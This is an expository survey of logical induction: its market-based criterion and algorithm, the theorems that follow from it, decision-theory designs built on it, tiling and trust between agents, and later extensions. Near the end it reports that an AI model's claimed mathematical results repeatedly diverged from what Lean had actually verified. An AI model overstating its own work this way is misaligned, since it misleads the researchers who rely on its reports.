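This trader never loses money. If the mismatch were 10 cents every day, the trader would gain a cent a day forever and exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the total of (1 − s)² over all days must therefore be finite. A mismatch of 10 cents can occur a million times but not infinitely often, and the sum of the two prices approaches 1. The same holds if the trader looks at a new statement every day, provided it can write down the statements in polynomial time.

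### An algorithm that meets the criterion

The criterion would be of little use if nothing could satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates both the traders and the market:

1. **List the traders.** No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the first n traders take part.
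2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader, the algorithm makes one version that can lose at most $1, one that can lose at most $2, and so on. If a version has $3 left in some plausible world and its next order could lose $6 there, the algorithm cuts the order by at least half. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so a large enough cap never affects it.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm merges all the versions into a single "trading firm". The version of trader k with a cap of b dollars gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the firm can't lose more than $2 in total. If any version could gain without limit, so could the firm, since it owns a fixed fraction of that version's gains.
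4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's orders on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's total gain is then always less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1.

The firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did. But the firm can never gain more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

A fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist in step 4. The firm's order is a rule that depends on the prices, so the algorithm can work out how the firm would respond to any prices before choosing them. The argument uses a function that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. This function is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, a set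 of prices that it leaves unchanged.

For instance, suppose the firm trades only one statement and orders 2 − 4p shares at price p. The fixed point is 0.5, where it orders nothing. If it orders 2 − p shares instead, it buys at every price, and the fixed point is 1, where it pays $1 for a share that can't be worth more than $1. In general, at a fixed point the firm can only buy at $1, sell at $0 or not trade, so it cannot profit.

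Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the prices, and the exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries combinations of fractions until one is close enough. It can check each combination because the firm's order involves only finitely many statements, which can be true or false in finitely many ways.

### Late digits of π

Let φₙ be the statement that a certain very late digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the digit's position with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the position for n = 4 already has too many digits to write out in full. A trader can write φₙ quickly by naming the function, but does not have enough time to calculate the digit before day n.

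Suppose the market always prices φₙ at 6 cents on day n. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that digit, then buys a share in the current day's statement, and so on. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $60. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, its shares have paid about $100, for a gain of about $40. The trader may lose money at first, and would be down $1.20 if none of its first 20 digits were 7s. But it never holds more than one unresolved share, and if the frequency of 7s approaches 10 percent, its losses stay bounded while its gains grow without limit.

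If the price were always 14 cents, a similar trader could sell shares, receiving $140 for every 1,000 and paying out about $100. More generally, the price on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. Once a digit is known, the price of its share moves to $0 or $1.

The result assumes that the digits look random to efficient traders, meaning that no method such a trader could use, even one that uses market prices, can pick out an infinite series of these statements in which the frequency of 7s differs from 10 percent. If such a method existed, a trader could profit from it, and market prices would have to reflect it.

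EvOp is based on the idea of waiting for one result before betting again. The same idea lets a logical inductor handle cases like the growing groups of coin predictions, where the overall frequency of heads never converges. The inductor's prices still approach 50 cents if traders cannot efficiently predict the next group.

### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from reasoning about unproved statements. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. They took this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit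 them.

**The probabilities become coherent.** If the price of a statement moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must settle. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, statements that the axioms refute have probability 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The probability of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a statement approached 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 but own more and more shares, and in some plausible world every share would be worth $1. This counts as exploiting the market, even though the trader is never sure of a profit.

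**Theorems can get high probabilities before they are proved.** If an efficient program writes out a series of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying shares at those prices, waiting for each to pay out before buying the next, and make at least 10 cents on each.

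Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many formulas without proof, and in the analogy Hardy checks enough of them to start trusting the rest, including those whose proofs are beyond him.

A logical inductor also learns relationships between statements that it can't yet settle. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The day-n prices of "the output for input n is 0", "… is 1" and "… is 2" will add up to a total that approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes far longer than n days. This property includes everything that *Inductive Coherence* required, so logical induction covers the aims of both earlier papers.

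The result applies when an efficient program can list statements that are all true, or that all stand in the same relationship, so it does not mean that a logical inductor can guess the answer to any hard problem. When no efficient trader can predict which statements are true, as with statements about the digits of π, the prices reflect only how often such statements are true.

Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor based on it can become confident that no proof of a contradiction exists below a given length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1. But the price of "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on proof length, approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

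**A logical inductor can price statements about its own prices.** Let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents. If it were clearly lower, χₙ would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, χₙ would be false and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. A logical inductor avoids such paradoxes by limiting how precisely traders can respond to prices, whereas a reflective oracle avoids them by randomizing its answers.

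**Its current probabilities reflect its forecasts of later ones.** The probability a logical inductor gives a statement now approaches its current estimate of the probability it will give that statement on a chosen later day. Suppose it considers later probabilities of 30 percent and 90 percent equally likely. Its current probability should then be about 60 percent. Roughly speaking, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95 percent, it would give the statement at least about 95 percent now.

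This trust has an exception. Let φ be the statement "my later price for φ will be below 50 cents". If the inductor knew that the later price would be at least 50 cents, it should treat φ as false, not as 50 percent likely. The theorem allows for this by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. If the inductor knows only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns φ a probability of about 50 percent.

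The self-trust theorem bears on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor. The inductor can trust its later prices without calculating them. But the theorem covers only the same inductor on a later day, not a successor with a different design or goals.

**It can accept new axioms.** In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by that of ψ. Applying this formula to a logical inductor's prices, with results capped at 100 percent, gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, as long as ψ is consistent with them. The cap is needed because early prices can be badly wrong. For example, if "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped formula gives 1,200 percent.

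### Limits

All of these results describe what happens in the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices on day 23 were all set to zero, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one bad day. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

No program can calculate how long one must wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for each statement φ and each margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is provable. One could then find out whether φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if φ is provable. The second looks for a margin and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is still more than that margin below $1. It succeeds if φ is not provable, because the price then settles below $1. But no program can decide in general which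 statements are provable, so the supposed program cannot exist. This argument applies to every logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations.

The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. With only ten statements and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ possible sets of prices, or about 10²⁰. The real search covers many more statements and much finer prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not work out a running time. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is also impractical, but whose basic idea of rewarding accurate experts appears in many useful methods in statistics and machine learning.

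The computing time also affects what it means for a logical inductor to anticipate proofs. The theorem compares days rather than computing time, so calculating the prices for day n may take longer than proving the nth theorem directly. The inductor has an advantage only when the time needed for proofs grows even faster than the time needed for prices. The theorem covers such cases because it holds however quickly the proofs get longer.

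Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a general statement, and finds that all of them hold, should become certain of the statement in the limit. This is one of the 17 properties, but it can't be combined with the others, because no computable method can both satisfy it and become coherent. For the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor can become nearly certain that the output on each new input will be one of these numbers, but its probability that this holds for every input stays below 1 if no proof exists.

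*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also acknowledges that the updating mechanism is not very transparent. The inductor sets prices by searching for values that balance the orders of many traders, and it does not record which argument or pattern moved a particular price. The paper leaves open whether there is a more principled account of how one inference should change a probability.

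A logical inductor can't focus its computation on the statements a decision depends on. It sets prices for whatever statements its traders trade, whereas a person with an hour to make a decision works on the questions that matter to it and stops when the answer is clear enough. Garrabrant and colleagues counted the ability to do this among the properties they had not achieved, and anyone who wants to build an agent around a logical inductor has to supply the decision-making separately.

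## Attempts to build a decision-maker on logical induction

An agent that chooses by expected utility needs beliefs, before it chooses, about what will happen if it takes each action. Its choice is then the output of a calculation it hasn't finished, so its uncertainty is logical. MIRI's researchers expected logical induction to help with decision theory because Garrabrant and colleagues had shown how to assign probabilities to the results of such calculations, even ones that use those probabilities. The obvious design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility given each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

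### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should take the $10. But if it takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. An agent that reasons with such statements can end up choosing the $5.

This happens even to agents that rely on proofs. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". A programmer might reasonably tell the agent to take the $5 as soon as it finds a proof of S. If S is provable, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, which makes both halves of S true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication, □S → S, from the agent's source code. By Löb's theorem, it then proves S, so the agent takes the $5. Löb's theorem is also why FairBot cooperates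 with itself.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that probabilities don't remove the problem, because some logical inductors make the obvious agent take the $5 forever. In these inductors, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. A trader can assemble such a bet from ordinary shares. Let T be "the agent takes the $10" and G be "the agent gets $10". If T costs 2 cents and "T and G" costs 1 cent, the probability of G given T is 50 percent. The trader sells one share in "T and G" for 1 cent and buys half a share in T for 1 cent. If the agent takes the $5, both statements are false and the trader breaks even.

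Such sales push down the price of "T and G", so a rich trader can keep the expected value of taking the $10 close to zero. The agent therefore takes the $5, the bets are void, and the trader can repeat this the next day. This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because no other trader can profit by correcting a belief about something that never happens.

Sam Eisenstat replied in a comment that an inductor would handle this example if it always respected the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. But this fix works only if the agent can prove what each action leads to, and researchers wanted to use logical induction for decisions where it can't.

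### Forced exploration

Another remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant considered an agent that takes any action to which its inductor assigns a probability below a small number ε. If ε is 1 percent, the agent takes the $10 whenever the price of T drops below 1 cent. The rich trader's bets then count, and the trader loses money. In the long run the agent takes the $10 about 99 percent of the time.

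Exploration can be dangerous, since an agent that makes a million decisions would deliberately make about 10,000 bad ones. Garrabrant thought a larger problem was that an action can have different consequences when the agent takes it as an experiment. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability its inductor assigned to the agent taking the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99 percent of days gets about $104 on each of those days, while one that takes the $10 on 99 percent of days gets only about $11. But the inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change that day's bonus, and taking the $10 is always worth $5 more. The agent learns this, so it usually takes the $10 and gets about $11.

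This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The same thing goes wrong in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy the agent's move. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's experimental defections, so the agent does better when it makes them and learns to defect. The opponent then comes to expect defection, and both end up defecting.

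Asymptotic decision theory, another early design, compares whole strategies instead of single actions. It starts with a list of models that each predict a payoff for every strategy, and discards those that are wrong in the long run about the strategy the agent actually follows. It then looks for a strategy that does well in the remaining models. However, a model can be right about the agent's actual strategy and wrong about all the others, so the choice of strategy depends heavily on which models are on the list.

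### When knowing more makes an agent do worse

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even if the predictor foresees every experiment. Each day someone tosses a coin. The agent sees how it lands and then takes the $5 or the $10. On heads, the agent also gets $100 if a predictor who hasn't seen the coin expects the agent to take the $5 on tails.

The best policy is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which earns $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. An agent built on a logical inductor almost always takes the $10 and earns $10. On tails there is no bonus to win, so it has no reason to give up $5. On heads it would like the bonus, but can no longer affect what it would do on tails. Garrabrant compared this to keeping secrets, where it can be worth giving up a little to behave the same way whether or not one has a secret, as poker players routinely do.

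Before the toss, the agent would want to commit to the better policy, so it has a reason to replace its own decision procedure. Garrabrant considered this a particularly bad sign for a decision theory. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for problems like this. In his theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. This is straightforward for a coin toss, but for a logical fact the agent would have to go back to the prices its inductor assigned before working the fact out, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

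### Boundedly rational inductive agents

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoided the first obstacle by not using beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. They call an agent that meets their criterion a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Abram Demski was at MIRI, and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon University.

In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate eₜ of that reward. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent is meant to maximize only the current round's reward.

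A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can calculate within a certain time. It must meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** For any ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must eventually stay below ε.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests, and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

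Neither requirement is much use alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can be higher. To meet both, the agent has to match every promise that holds up in tests and earn that much on average.

This solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always right, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate 1, and it must take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds to avoid overestimating. A hypothesis that promises nothing for the $10 doesn't change this, because the agent only has to respond to promises higher than its estimate.

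### A bet on π and an adversarial offer

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which nobody can do. If the digit is unpredictable, the bet is worth 0.5, so it seems rational to take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues can't guarantee this choice for a single bet, but they can for a long series, such as one where the bet in round t pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of π.

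The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and get 0.6" is always correct, so the agent must eventually estimate its reward at 0.6 or more and earn at least 0.6 on average. If it bet on π in a tenth of the rounds, it would average only 0.59, so the share of rounds in which it bets must shrink toward zero.

If the certain payment is only 0.4, the agent should bet. Consider the hypothesis "bet on π and get 0.49". As long as the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test and reaches about +10 after 1,000 tests. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent has to average at least 0.5, which it can do only by betting nearly every time. The record of "bet on π and get 0.7" falls by about 0.2 per test, so the agent may reject this hypothesis, though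 it can never stop testing it altogether.

The other example is an offer that pays only if the agent refuses it. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice. If it were going to choose A, B would be worth 1, so it should choose B. If it were going to choose B, B would be worth 0, so it should choose A. So no deterministic agent can both know the values of the options and choose the better one.

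A BRIA avoids this problem. B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so every hypothesis that recommends B and predicts a positive reward fails its tests. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent learns to take A.

Researchers who study learning from rewards often judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it got and the reward the best option would have given. By that measure the BRIA does badly. Its regret is 0.5 in every round, because B would have given 1 if the agent had taken it without changing its program. An agent can get its average regret down to zero by randomizing in a way its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, and they show that low regret can be a bad goal. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability p, the reward for A is 0.25 + p/2,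 and the reward for B is p/4 higher than for A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses B has no regret but gets only 0.25.

People still disagree about whether there is any fact about what B would have paid. In October 2026, jessicata argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that questions about what would follow if a program gave an output it doesn't give are not well posed. If that is right, a theory that doesn't depend on answers to such questions has a considerable advantage.

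### Choosing by auction

One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each round it bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overpromises soon runs out of money.

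Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. For example, hypothesis i might get 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so it will always eventually have enough for another test. But the allowances for all hypotheses in round n total only about 1.64/n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance given so far, which is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, or an average of 0.012 per round.

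Setting a logical inductor's prices requires searching for a fixed point, whereas an auction only requires finding the highest bid. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. If it had only the same amount, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

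### When two such agents play each other

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes is possible. For any mixture of outcomes of a two-player game in which each player gets more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, there are two BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to that mixture. Conversely, every BRIA eventually averages at least the amount it could guarantee itself, if it considers some very simple hypotheses.

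In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot, a player can guarantee itself only 1 by defecting, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time and get nearly 2 each, without reading each other's source code. In the folk theorem for repeated games, players cooperate to avoid later punishment, but a BRIA aims only at its current reward.

The proof shows how the cooperation survives. Suppose both agents cooperate in 96 percent of rounds and each estimates a payoff of 1.9. In the remaining rounds, one agent runs tests while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" predicts more than 1.9, so the agent has to test it, but it does so only when its opponent also defects. The agent gets 1 each time, so the hypothesis's record falls by 2 per test. Even "cooperate and get 2" fails, because the agent tests it against a defecting opponent and gets 0.

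These tests are very unrepresentative, which the criterion allows because it requires the agent to keep testing but not to test under typical conditions. The theorem therefore shows that agents with this kind of rationality can cooperate, but not that they will. Other BRIAs defect nearly all the time. Program equilibrium similarly allows many possible outcomes.

### What the theory keeps and drops

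BRIAs take several ideas from logical induction. Both theories compare a reasoner with a class of efficient competitors, limit the influence of competitors that have done badly, and give guarantees only in the long run. But a BRIA estimates one number per round instead of assigning probabilities to statements, and its estimates don't have to be logically coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could restore the coherence of a logical inductor. They also ask whether the frequencies of play between BRIAs converge to an equilibrium, and whether the theory could help build better practical systems.

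The theory deals with part of the first obstacle. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that can run the agent's program also foresees its tests, so leaving the second box always pays more and the agent learns to leave it. If the predictor is no more powerful than the agent, it may fail to foresee the tests, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn this. The second obstacle remains, because an agent that considers only its current reward has no reason to take the $5 on tails. The theory seems to have no published extensions.

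### Trust between an agent and its successors

Demski later returned to the question behind the second obstacle, which is when an agent would want to change its own decision procedure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance. The other agent can be a later version of the same agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. A safety property that doesn't tile may disappear once an AI system can modify itself.

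Earlier work on tiling studied agents that rely on proofs, for which Löb's theorem was an obstacle. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so Demski and colleagues used agents that maximize expected utility and follow updateless decision theory. Until then, the claim that this theory tiles was only a conjecture, as *In defense of open minded UDT* acknowledges, and a commenter there thought it was probably false.

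Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to everything it might observe. They assume that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. The agent then gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so never has to trust a later one.

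A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, but may fail to coordinate those decisions. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns an 80 percent chance to pressing red the other time, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. Such an agent would gain by turning itself into the first kind, so any tiling theorem for it must assume that these situations do not arise.

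In the strongest theorem by Demski and colleagues, the agent knows that its later action will be the best one according to its decision procedure, but not which action that will be, as Vingean reflection requires. The theorem also assumes that a self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best action. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and admit that it is strong. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

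They hoped to replace such assumptions with logical induction, whose self-trust theorem concerns an inductor's own later prices. One difficulty is again that the inductor's early beliefs are poor. Ideally the agent would use what it has since worked out, unless it had a good reason not to. In their example, a predictor tosses a biased coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Nobody has worked out how to make an inductor treat its own calculations the way the agent should treat the practice tosses.

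The other difficulty is that an updateless agent has to consider every state of belief it might be in, but a full description of an inductor's prices on a given day is much longer than any statement it prices that day. Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that solves this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a tiling theorem would follow with a few more conditions, but have not proved one.

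A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, dropped the assumption that self-modification is a special action that always works. Instead, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, from January 2026, Demski called this an incremental improvement. While preparing a further theorem, he came back to a relative of the five-and-ten problem. His 2026 essay *Coherent care* points out that an agent can't calculate its expected utility given an action that it is certain not to take. To fix this, he favours a "trembling hand", which gives every action a tiny probability and then lets that probability shrink towards zero.

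Demski has since given these questions lower priority, according to his profile from the research training program MATS (*Abram Demski*). He now models trust with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

In *What comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes working with Anson Berns on a decision-maker based on logical induction. They restated existing results about when to defer to someone else's judgement in terms of logical induction, which gave them a criterion for trustworthiness, and then looked for designs that meet it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean theorem statements, and had several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He also listed weaknesses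 in their mathematical model. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and are not updateless, and it ignores self-fulfilling predictions.

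## Logical induction in mathematics, philosophy and later alignment theory

Researchers have also applied logical induction to questions unrelated to decisions. Some kept its market but changed one part, such as how long the traders may compute, what they bet on, or when a share pays out. Philosophers and the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI alignment theory, have mostly approached uncertainty about mathematics in other ways.

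### Stronger traders and final prices

Garrabrant and colleagues limited the traders to polynomial time, but this matters less than it seems, because every such logical inductor contains another that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The second inductor consists of the first one's prices and list of proved statements on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the nth being day 2^(2ⁿ).

Suppose a trader could exploit this slower market by computing for 2^(nᶜ) steps on its nth day, for some fixed c. That day is day N = 2^(2ⁿ) of the original market. Since nᶜ eventually stays below 2ⁿ, N steps are eventually enough. A polynomial-time trader could therefore copy the first trader's orders on these days, do nothing on all others, and exploit the original market, which is impossible. The stronger guarantee requires a long wait, since the fifth set of prices arrives on day 4,294,967,296 of the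 original market.

The prices that a logical inductor finally settles on are coherent, but a market that charged them from the first day would not be a logical inductor. Suppose the axioms leave open every combination of truth values for the statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … At least one of "φ₁ and φ₂" and "φ₁ and not φ₂" costs at most half as much as φ₁, so by adding more statements a trader can find combinations that are as cheap as it likes. It buys 2 shares in one that costs less than 1/4 of a dollar, 4 shares in one that costs less than 1/16, 8 shares in one that costs less than 1/64, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, but there is no limit to what its shares are worth across the plausible worlds. This doesn't work against a logical inductor, because the price of a combination rises once a trader keeps trying to buy it.

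One response is to weaken the criterion so that it accepts these final prices. Another is to require a universal method, one that meets the criterion for any deductive process it is given. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does this, but a fixed list of prices can't, because a process with different axioms would prove statements that the list prices at zero. According to unpublished work, the weaker criterion and the original one accept the same universal methods.

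### Forecasting with incomplete models

A Bayesian forecaster is reliable if the true source of its observations is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has to predict everything, so the forecaster must be more complex than the world it predicts. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy, then affiliated with MIRI, used a market to avoid this requirement.

If every second digit in a sequence of zeros and ones repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, a forecaster should learn to predict the repetition even if the first digit of each pair follows no pattern it could ever learn. An incomplete model represents this partial knowledge as a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. In this case, the set contains all the distributions in which the second digit of each pair is certain to match the first.

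Kosoy's main theorem can be stated as follows. Let H be a countable collection of incomplete models. Then there is a forecaster F such that, for every model M in H and every distribution μ in M, if μ generates the observations x₁, x₂, …, then with probability 1

dₙ(Fₙ(x₁…xₙ), Mₙ(x₁…xₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Fₙ(x₁…xₙ), the forecast after n observations, is a probability distribution over whole sequences. Mₙ(x₁…xₙ) is the set of distributions that the model still allows after those observations. If only finitely many observations are possible at each step, and M contains every mixture of its members, one can obtain Mₙ by conditioning each member of M on the observations so far and including the limits of the resulting distributions. The distance dₙ measures how far the forecast is from the nearest distribution in Mₙ. These distances must be chosen in advance, and they determine how far ahead the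 forecast has to be accurate.

In the example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match, and that the pair ten places later will too. The theorem holds for every μ in M, so it still applies if an adversary chooses the first digit of each pair, even after seeing the forecasts. If several models in H are correct, the forecast approaches all of them.

The proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecaster. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30 percent of the time it picks its report uniformly at random. Each report then has a probability of at least 10 percent, whatever the sensor is measuring. If the forecast for 0 is only 4 percent, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the report is 0. That share is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the model. A theorem about convex sets guarantees that some such bet exists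 whenever the forecast is outside the model's set of distributions. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers together never make a profit. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, also used to prove that reflective oracles exist, shows that this is possible. No single gambler can then gain without limit, so the forecast can't stay away from a correct model.

Kosoy described the method as a generalization of logical induction, with random observations in place of theorems. This extension by an insider gives up one of the original's main achievements, because Kosoy did not analyse computation and the proof gives no program for finding the forecasts. Part of the technique also has origins in statistics, where similar ideas had appeared under the name "defensive forecasting", in which the forecaster gives a single probability for the next digit.

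### Bets that no proof will settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) designed a prediction market for claims that no finite set of observations can confirm or refute, such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …". An ordinary prediction market can handle a claim that can be confirmed, such as "Bob will die", by paying $1 per share when he does. It can also handle a claim that can be refuted, such as "Bob is immortal", by paying $1 immediately and taking it back if he dies.

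They called logical induction the crown jewel of work on logical uncertainty, but saw three limitations. It does not use the structure of "some" and "every", so it doesn't relate the price of "some number has property F" to the prices of "1 has F", "2 has F" and so on the way probability theory would. It depends on a particular formal theory, so it can't explain why anyone should trust that theory. It is also hard to extend to claims about the physical world.

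The obvious remedy, checking only the numbers up to t on day t, can give the wrong answer forever. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to t for every t.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead treated each share as a position in a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The owner of a share in "some number has F" may exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has F", for any finite list of numbers. The owner of a share in "every number has F" must accept in exchange a share in "all of these numbers have F", for a finite list that an opponent chooses. Each exchange removes a "some" or an "every", until only a calculation remains and the share pays $1 or nothing.

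By their main theorem, the price of a statement approaches $1 if some program can win the game for it against every other program. This differs from provability in both directions, as these true statements show:

| Statement | Long-run price in a logical inductor for Peano Arithmetic | Long-run price in the game market |
|---|---|---|
| A particular program stops | $1 | $1 |
| Peano Arithmetic is consistent | Between $0 and $1 | $1 |
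| Every program has a number of steps within which it stops, if it ever stops | $1 | Not covered by the theorem |

For the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, the opponent must choose a finite list of supposed proofs. None of them proves a contradiction, so the owner of the share wins without doing anything. The last statement is true by logic alone. If the program stops, the number is the step at which it stops, and if it never stops, any number will do. But to win the game, the owner must name a large enough number of steps for any program the opponent chooses. A program that could always do this could also determine whether any given program stops, and no program can do that. No program can always win for the opponent either, since it would lose to a program that had the right numbers built in.

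The result for consistency depends on a doubtful step. The rules let a player pass while it works out its move, with no deadline. Someone who has bet that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent could therefore pass forever, and the owner of the opposite share would never get paid. The proof of the theorem is a few lines long and does not seem to rule this out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh themselves call the theorem "somewhat weak", because it leaves open what happens to statements for which neither side has a winning program.

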